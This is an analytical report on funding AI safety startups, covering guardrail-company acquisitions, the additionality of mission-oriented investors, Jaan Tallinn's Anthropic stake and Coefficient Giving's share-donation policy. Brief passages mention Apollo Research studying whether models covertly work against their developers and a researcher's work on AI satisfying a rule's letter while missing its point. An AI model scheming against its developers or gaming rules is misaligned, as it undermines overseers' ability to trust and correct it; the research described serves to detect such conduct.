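Alice moved in the opposite direction. It had no plan to make advanced AI safer when it started, but entered the field because developers needed realistic attacks. Fiddler has changed its product while staying within responsible AI, moving from explaining decisions towards watching for failures.

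Acquisitions can redirect a company more abruptly. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. That September, CrowdStrike moved to buy Pangea and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, both to build broader AI security products. All three startups already sold security, so the deals did not move them further from alignment research. New Market Pitch expects many customers to get guardrails as part of a larger security package. That would put guardrails in more companies, as supporters of safety startups hope, but could leave fewer independent firms to test whether the guardrails work.

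SentinelOne, another security company, bought the AI guardrail maker Prompt Security in 2025 and a year later invested in Alice, which also sells AI guardrails.

Two acquisitions in 2024 show what can happen to the research. Snowflake, a data company, bought the technology of TruEra, which had started, like Fiddler, by explaining models' predictions. TruEra's evaluation software, TruLens, remained open source, so outsiders could still use it. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models for weaknesses, and used its technology in a product called AI Defense. The original product survived, but some of the effort moved from securing AI to applying it to cybersecurity when a team under Robust Intelligence's co-founder Yaron Singer released an open language model for that work.

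Apollo Research is the best current example of a company that has kept to its original subject, having continued since it became a company to study whether models work covertly against their developers. At OpenAI it will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. This work has only a handful of buyers, so a company that had given in to commercial pressure would probably have chosen another subject. Apollo will face a harder test when its two reports are due, because it may have to publish findings that embarrass a customer it would like to keep.

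## Whether mission-oriented investors change outcomes

A mission-oriented investor seeks a stated social result as well as, or ahead of, a financial return. Such investors paid for much of Anthropic's early growth and now own shares in several safety startups. Additionality is the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. These investments alone don't show additionality, because the companies might have done the same work with somebody else's money.

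### Three ways to make a difference

An investor can fund a company that others would refuse, offer it better terms, or change how it behaves. Better terms might mean a higher valuation, which lets the founders keep more of their company, or a willingness to wait longer for an exit. Investors can change a company's behaviour through a board seat, a condition in the contract, or persuasion.

Suppose two funds each put $5 million into a safety startup whose work would be worth $20 million to the public. One startup is popular with investors and had a 90% chance of raising the money elsewhere. The other had only a 20% chance. The expected gain from funding a startup is

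> Gain = chance that nobody else would have paid × value of the work

This comes to $2 million for the popular startup and $16 million for the unpopular one. An investor can do more good in the popular startup by changing its behaviour. If the investor persuaded it to publish a method it would otherwise have kept secret, and publication was worth $4 million to the public, the total gain would be $6 million.

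A fund's record of success is a poor guide to its additionality. Investors compete hardest for the startups that look most likely to succeed, so a fund that invests in them can have an impressive portfolio while having changed very little.

The gain also depends on where displaced investors put their money. A mission-oriented fund might take a $5 million place in a round that an ordinary venture firm wanted. The field gains $5 million if the venture firm then invests that amount in another safety startup, but nothing if it buys shares in a food delivery company.

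If the value of a company's work is negative, the formula gives a loss. An investor does the most damage by funding a harmful company that nobody else would have funded. The possibility of harm matters little for a solar panel maker but a great deal for a company that builds advanced AI.

### Evidence from other fields

Mission-oriented investors give up some profit. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Barber, Morse and Yasuda compared 159 venture funds that had a stated social or environmental aim with ordinary venture funds. The impact funds returned 4.7 percentage points less a year. Bad luck or poor management could explain part of that gap, so they also modelled how limited partners chose among the funds on offer. They estimated that limited partners knowingly accept returns 2.5 to 3.7 points lower for the sake of impact. Foundations, development organisations and public pension funds accept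 the largest reductions, while investors whose legal duties discourage them from giving up returns accept much smaller ones.

The study measured the returns investors gave up, not what the public got in exchange, but the size of the sacrifice indicates how much longer these investors could wait for a success. In the earlier example of a $50 million safety method, investors who want 25% a year could wait about three years if success would create a company worth $500 million. Investors who accept 21.3%, which is 3.7 points less, could wait about six months longer. The extra time would help a few startups, but not the version of the company that could only ever be worth $100 million.

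According to an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that proposes getting rid of impact investing, philanthropists think impact investors are greedy, ordinary investors think they are foolish, and funders who take risks with their grants become timid when they consider a company. AI safety has had a version of this problem, since a startup can be too commercial for some funders and not commercial enough for others. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund partly blamed its closure in August 2026 on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work, according to Manifund.

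The best evidence that money can rescue companies other investors would refuse comes from small government grants. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied more than 7,000 small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top. Companies just above the cut-off should closely resemble those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. An early award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased patenting and revenue. A later award of about $1 million had no clear effect on venture funding.

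Howell concludes that the early grants worked by paying for prototypes, which reduced investors' doubts about the technology, and probably not by serving as a seal of approval. The effects were larger for companies that had more trouble raising money.

If the result carried over exactly, 100 grants to safety startups would cost $15 million and lead to nine more venture-backed companies. That would be a big change for a field with only 25 funding rounds on New Market Pitch's main list for 2025. Several programmes already offer money on this scale. BlueDot Impact gives seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which can sometimes go to companies. Halcyon Futures, an incubator and grant-maker, invests up to $5 million in a company and "sometimes much more".

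The effect may be smaller for AI startups. A working prototype resolves most of an investor's uncertainty about a new battery, but an interpretability startup can have a working prototype and still have no customers. AI startups could also raise money much more easily in 2026 than energy startups could during most of the period Howell studied, and grants had less effect on companies that weren't short of money.

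Another worry is that mission-oriented money pushes out private money. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) tested this in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, using international data on venture-backed companies. Companies with both government-backed and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-backed investors. Markets with more government-backed venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more money per company. Brander and colleagues therefore think government money mostly added to private investment. Companies with mixed funding also had more successful exits, largely because they had raised more.

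This supports the common practice of mission-oriented funds investing alongside ordinary venture firms. However, the government money was not assigned at random, and government-backed funds may have picked companies or markets that were about to do well anyway. Exits are also a doubtful measure of success for safety. When Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, the startup's investors got their exit, but part of the team moved to other work.

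*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (2020), by Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, is the standard survey of the evidence on how investors change companies' behaviour. They reviewed research on three things investors do: pressing companies for specific reforms, moving money towards better companies, and exerting indirect influence, for example by endorsing or stigmatising a company. They found good support for the effect of pressing for reforms, partial support for the effect of moving money, and no empirical support for the effect of indirect influence.

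Asking companies to change is the best-supported way for investors to influence them, but these requests usually fail. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied a large investor's environmental, social and governance requests to US listed companies between 1999 and 2009, and counted 18% as successful. Kölbel and colleagues found that requests are more likely to succeed when they cost the company little. An AI developer might therefore agree to publish its test results but refuse to delay a profitable model by six months. Venture investors' board seats and vetoes give them more power than most shareholders in listed companies have, but a founder with many funding offers can avoid any investor who seems likely to use that power.

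According to the same review, moving money has the most effect on companies that need outside finance to grow and struggle to get it. Some safety startups are in that position in their first two years, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

All of these studies count a company's growth, or a reform that investors asked for, as a success. None needed to account for the possibility that a successful company had left the world worse off by existing. People disagree about whether this is true of companies that build AI models.

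### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups by 2023, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He invested in AI because he thought it was dangerous, and told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money into the company.

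In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million Series A. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose money supports Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic, also took part. Anthropic said it would use the money to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback more closely into their development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the company to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

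Tallinn had doubts from the start. He was glad to see a developer that focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. Instead of taking a board seat, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, because he wanted a director who shared his worries. Muehlhauser was a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He served until 2024.

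The public record shows little of what this influence achieved. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised an open letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Anthropic didn't sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn was disappointed by this and by the other developers he had funded. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, and he now wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train a model.

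He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, citing its method of training models to follow written principles and its decision to release its chatbot, Claude, much later than it could have. Neither example shows that investors made a difference, since the founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too little about safety. They might have made the same choices with any shareholders who let them. But a director can change decisions in private, so the lack of visible influence is only weak evidence that there was none.

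### Whether others would have paid

Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have been funded without him. He has written that its founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and that venture firms funded several other companies started by people who had left OpenAI. He believes the founders chose investors like him to keep venture firms' interest in profit from shaping their early strategy. He thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having such backers also helped with early hiring.

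The next funding round neither confirms nor refutes this. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism. FTX supplied about $500 million in exchange for non-voting shares, so most of the money also came from someone with a declared interest in reducing AI risk. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, according to Anthropic. Google's $300 million investment became public in early 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how popular a chatbot could be, so it is weak evidence of what venture firms would have paid in 2021.

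One of Tallinn's critics accepted, in an online exchange with him, that venture firms would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic therefore seems likely to have found the money anyway, perhaps a little later or from investors who pressed it harder to sell products. But this is mostly the judgement of people who were involved or followed events closely, and nobody has published a list of the offers Anthropic turned down.

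Whether Tallinn deserves credit or blame depends on this question and on whether Anthropic has made AI safer:

| | Anthropic makes AI safer overall | Anthropic makes AI more dangerous overall |
|---|---|---|
| Others would have paid | Little credit | Little blame |
| Nobody else would have paid | Great credit | Great blame |

If others would have funded Anthropic anyway, Tallinn has a good defence against the charge of speeding up AI. But he can then take little credit for any good Anthropic has done, except where his terms or his choice of director changed something.

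Mowshowitz draws a practical rule from the same logic. Asked whether people should invest in AI companies, he answered "Not if the company could plausibly be funding constrained", according to a comment quoted in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*. More money lets such a company develop AI faster. His rule is the reverse of the usual advice to impact investors, which is to look for companies that can't raise money elsewhere. The two rules are compatible if one applies to developers of advanced models and the other to companies that make those models safer. A company like Goodfire, which sells its tools partly as a way to make models more capable, is harder to classify.

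### The effect on safety and competition

The critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* argues that the safety community broadly supported Anthropic, including with engineers and money from friendly billionaires, and that the company then moved from internal research towards selling models to Amazon and the military. Anthropic's founders originally wanted to stay close enough to the most advanced models to study them, without racing ahead of other developers. People who think competition is the main danger see the company's later growth as the outcome Tallinn feared in 2021.

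Anthropic's defenders argue that Amazon would otherwise probably have put billions into a developer that cared less about alignment. On this view, Anthropic works like a tax on commercial enthusiasm for AI that funds alignment research. One defender estimated the tax rate at very roughly 50%.

That is much higher than the 6% of research computing that Anthropic has reported using for safety. The defender may have meant to include the effect of having a more careful company among the leaders, but if the tax is the resources that go into safety research, 6% is the better starting point.

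The tax argument is also stronger for later investors than for Tallinn. Amazon's money might otherwise have gone to another developer. If mission-oriented investors had supplied all of Anthropic's money, it would be fair to compare that investment with the best other use of the money, such as grants for safety research. The $124 million round was large by the standards of safety philanthropy, at more than three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, but it was less than 0.1% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by the time of its stock-market filing.

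Neither side can show what rivals would have done without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google already had strong reasons to compete with each other, so Anthropic's entry may have changed the pace only slightly. But a company that supplies leading models to many businesses must have some effect on its competitors' plans. The effect on safety is just as uncertain, because other developers might have hired the same researchers.

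### Where the profits go

Tallinn invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety, and his main defence of this policy doesn't depend on changing how companies behave. Suppose an investor buys shares for $20 million, they rise a hundredfold, and the investor gives half of the $2 billion to safety work. If a venture firm had bought the same shares, the profit would have gone to the firm and its limited partners, so the investor's purchase adds $1 billion to safety funding.

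Giving away investment profits is a fourth kind of additionality, which the usual list of three leaves out because most investors keep their profits. It should be compared with giving away the $20 million at the start, when fewer funders supported the field and each grant might have achieved more. A hundredfold gain easily makes up for the lost advantage of giving early, but nobody could count on such a gain in 2021.

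Tallinn adds that the policy supplies money when it is most useful, because if AI advances quickly, both the value of his shares and the need for safety work rise. But he concedes that the policy has a serious weakness. If AI became dangerous within a few years, his money might still be tied up in private company shares he couldn't sell.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in autumn 2026 should ease that problem, although early shareholders often have to wait some months to sell. The listing could also release far more money for charity than Anthropic's early investors will give. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Only some of this will go to AI safety. The founders might also have made the same pledges whoever had invested in 2021,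 so only the profit on Tallinn's own shares can be credited to his investment.

Tallinn supplied $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, according to Manifund, and Moskovitz supplied $29 million. No public account shows how much of either sum came from AI investments.

Safety funding that depends on AI shares is vulnerable to a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. If a donor had $1 billion, 80% of it in AI shares, a fall that size would leave $360 million. If the donor gave away 5% of the total each year, grants would drop from $50 million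 to $18 million.

Another comment suggested that this might not matter, since AI would presumably advance more slowly after a crash and the money would be less urgently needed. Tallinn's argument implies the same. The point is reasonable for research on future systems, but weaker for an organisation with 30 employees, which can't lay them off during a slump and rehire them when share prices recover.

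Owning shares may also affect an investor's judgement. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and worried that a stake would bias him in its favour. Tallinn said the signal made him hesitate too. One critic proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers could consider them before joining and others could later hold the managers to account. This would take almost no effort, though an ordinary founder might well prefer an investor who kept quiet.

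### Newer funds and what they have shown

Several mission-oriented investors now put money into companies that work on AI safety or close to it. The information they publish is mostly about what they have bought:

| Investor | Size | Investments | Measure of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Fund | No figure | Lucid Computing, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Chimera Cybersecurity and others | None |
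| Metaplanet (Tallinn's firm) | No figure for the firm; Tallinn had invested over $100 million by 2023 | Sequent and others | None |
| Macroscopic | No figure for investments | Anthropic's first two large rounds, under an earlier name | None |
| Coefficient Giving | Expects investments of hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027 | No list | None |
| Halcyon Futures | Up to $5 million for a company, sometimes much more | No list | 30 organisations launched, $500 million of follow-on funding |

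The Safe AI Fund is the closest to an ordinary venture fund. Beyond the companies already named, Ralston lists Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses against attacks, and investments related to biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data-centre security. These investments reflect a broad idea of safety. Small businesses would buy protection from hackers even if nobody worried about advanced AI, and plenty of investors fund cybersecurity.

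Ralston describes investors in safety startups as "chasing returns", with the wider benefit as a side effect. A fund that chose companies purely for returns would pick those that other investors also wanted. It could still change outcomes if it recognised good safety startups earlier than others, or if its advice and contacts helped them grow. An early-stage fund has a better chance of doing so than a late-stage one, because fewer investors have heard of the companies it considers.

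Sequent, a London startup that raised $2.2 million in November 2026, is a more specific case. Metaplanet and another investor, Frachtis, led the round together (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Sequent's product, Alan, looks for mathematical proofs that software follows its rules. A proof covers every case, including those that nobody thought to test. An engineer writes a rule in ordinary language, such as that no user may withdraw more than their balance. AI then searches for a proof, and a separate program that uses no AI checks each step and rejects any proof with a mistake.

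Sequent grew out of an error by its chief executive, Charles Cooper, who in 2021 accidentally introduced a fault into a tool that many cryptocurrency projects relied on. Two years later, attackers used the fault to take more than $60 million. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at DeepMind, offered to help prove the tool correct and became Sequent's technical chief. The first paying customer is Curve, one of the exchanges that had lost money.

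How much difference Metaplanet made here depends on what Frachtis and others would have done without it. Frachtis was willing to lead the round jointly, so the company might have raised at least part of the money anyway. But $2.2 million is less than the median US seed round in 2026, and methods used mostly in fields such as aircraft control are not an obvious choice for venture firms. A mission-oriented investor plausibly matters more in a deal like this than in any round Anthropic has raised since 2023.

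The effect on AI safety is also uncertain. Sequent's first customer wants to protect its depositors, which is a security problem. The same method could help check code that AI systems write, and Kumar used to study how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its point. How much the company works on such uses will depend partly on who pays for them.

Macroscopic makes both grants and investments in its areas of interest, which within AI are cooperation between advanced AI systems, the welfare of AI systems, and preventing misuse. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million. If it kept its early Anthropic shares, their rise in value could pay for a large part of its giving. Its example would then support Tallinn's argument about profits better than any claim about changing companies.

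Halcyon Futures has published more about its results than other mission-oriented investors. It reports $500 million of follow-on funding across 30 organisations, or about $17 million each on average. But that total would be just as high if Halcyon had only been good at spotting people whom others were about to fund. One or two large companies could account for most of it, and some of the money may have come from grant-makers who would have spent it on safety anyway.

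### Coefficient Giving's equity policy

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn take opposite approaches to profits. On 22 October 2026, Coefficient announced that, by default, neither it nor the foundation Good Ventures will keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies Coefficient invests in. It will donate the shares to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives two reasons. Coefficient wants to be able to fund companies on a large scale because they do some of the most important safety work, and it wants its AI policy work to be credibly independent.

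Coefficient would have a conflict of interest if it owned part of a company that tests AI models and also paid for campaigns for compulsory testing, because the resulting law could make it richer. Opponents could fairly object even if Coefficient had supported the law for good reasons. Once it has given the shares away, it gains no money from the law, though it would presumably still want the companies it chose to do well.

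Buying shares also lets some of the money return to charity. Suppose Coefficient invests $10 million in a safety startup and the shares are eventually worth $30 million. The Against Malaria Foundation has raised $1.14 billion and funded 474 million nets, or about $2.40 per net, so $30 million could fund around 12 million more. If Coefficient had given the company a $10 million grant instead, the profit would have gone to the founders and other shareholders. The foundation warns that the arrangement will produce no cash for some time and that it still needs ordinary donations.

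The policy has drawbacks for AI safety. None of the profit will pay for more safety work, unless Coefficient spends more on safety because the malaria charity needs less from it. Shares often carry votes, and the charity has no particular expertise in running an AI company. Coefficient would therefore have to get most of its influence from the conditions it attaches to its funding or the prospect of more. Research from other fields suggests that pressing a company for specific reforms is the most reliable way for an investor to change it, so giving up votes could matter.

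Coefficient expects grants to remain its main tool, according to Manifund. It could accept an expected loss that would ruin an ordinary fund, so it has an unusual chance to back safety companies that venture firms refuse. But the expected total of hundreds of millions of dollars is similar to the market count's total for 2025. If Coefficient spends that much on companies that venture firms already want, it could displace much private investment.

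Giving away shares in these companies doesn't make Coefficient's own funding independent of AI, since the wealth behind it may depend on AI in other ways. The Next Web makes the broader point that money for charities comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or a company's budget. People who want independent scrutiny of those companies need funders whose money doesn't depend on the companies' success.

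### What a convincing study would compare

No study appears to have measured how much difference funds make by investing in AI safety companies. A convincing study would compare startups that such a fund backed with similar ones it nearly backed. If the fund scored its applicants, researchers could use Howell's method and compare those just above and just below the cut-off. For stronger evidence, a fund with more good applicants than it could finance could choose among equally rated startups by lottery.

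The rejected startups show what would have happened without the investment. If 60% of the funded startups were still working on safety after four years, but so were 55% of the rejected ones, the investment would appear to have made little difference. Like any test of drift from safety, the study would also need to compare the funded startups with ordinary venture-backed startups and grant-funded projects.

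A startup's later funding, revenue and survival are easy to measure, but it can improve all three by abandoning safety for something that sells better. Researchers would learn more from how much staff time goes to safety, which methods the company publishes, how many developers use them, and whether independent testers find fewer faults in those developers' models. They would still learn little about rare disasters, because a study lasting a few years would almost certainly not observe one.

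There are too few safety startups to test quickly whether mission-oriented investors change outcomes. A simple comparison would need about 240 funded startups and 240 rejected ones to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Howell found. The longest available list for 2025 has 40 funding rounds. Several funds would have to pool their records for years, or accept a study that could detect only very large effects.

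Grants offer more data. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received grants averaging about $30,000. If all 33 were endorsed, another 58 endorsed projects got no grant. Comparing the two groups in 2028 would take little work, but the funded projects were probably somewhat stronger to begin with, and such small grants may have small effects.

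A fund could also collect evidence before it invests by asking each startup what other offers it has, on what terms, and what it will do if the fund says no. It could publish the combined answers once they are no longer commercially sensitive. Founders have some reason to exaggerate their other offers when negotiating a price, so the fund would do better to ask again after the deal is signed. If nine in ten startups had another offer on similar terms, then to show that investing in them made a difference, the fund would need evidence that it changed how those companies behaved or put the profits to better use than other investors would have.
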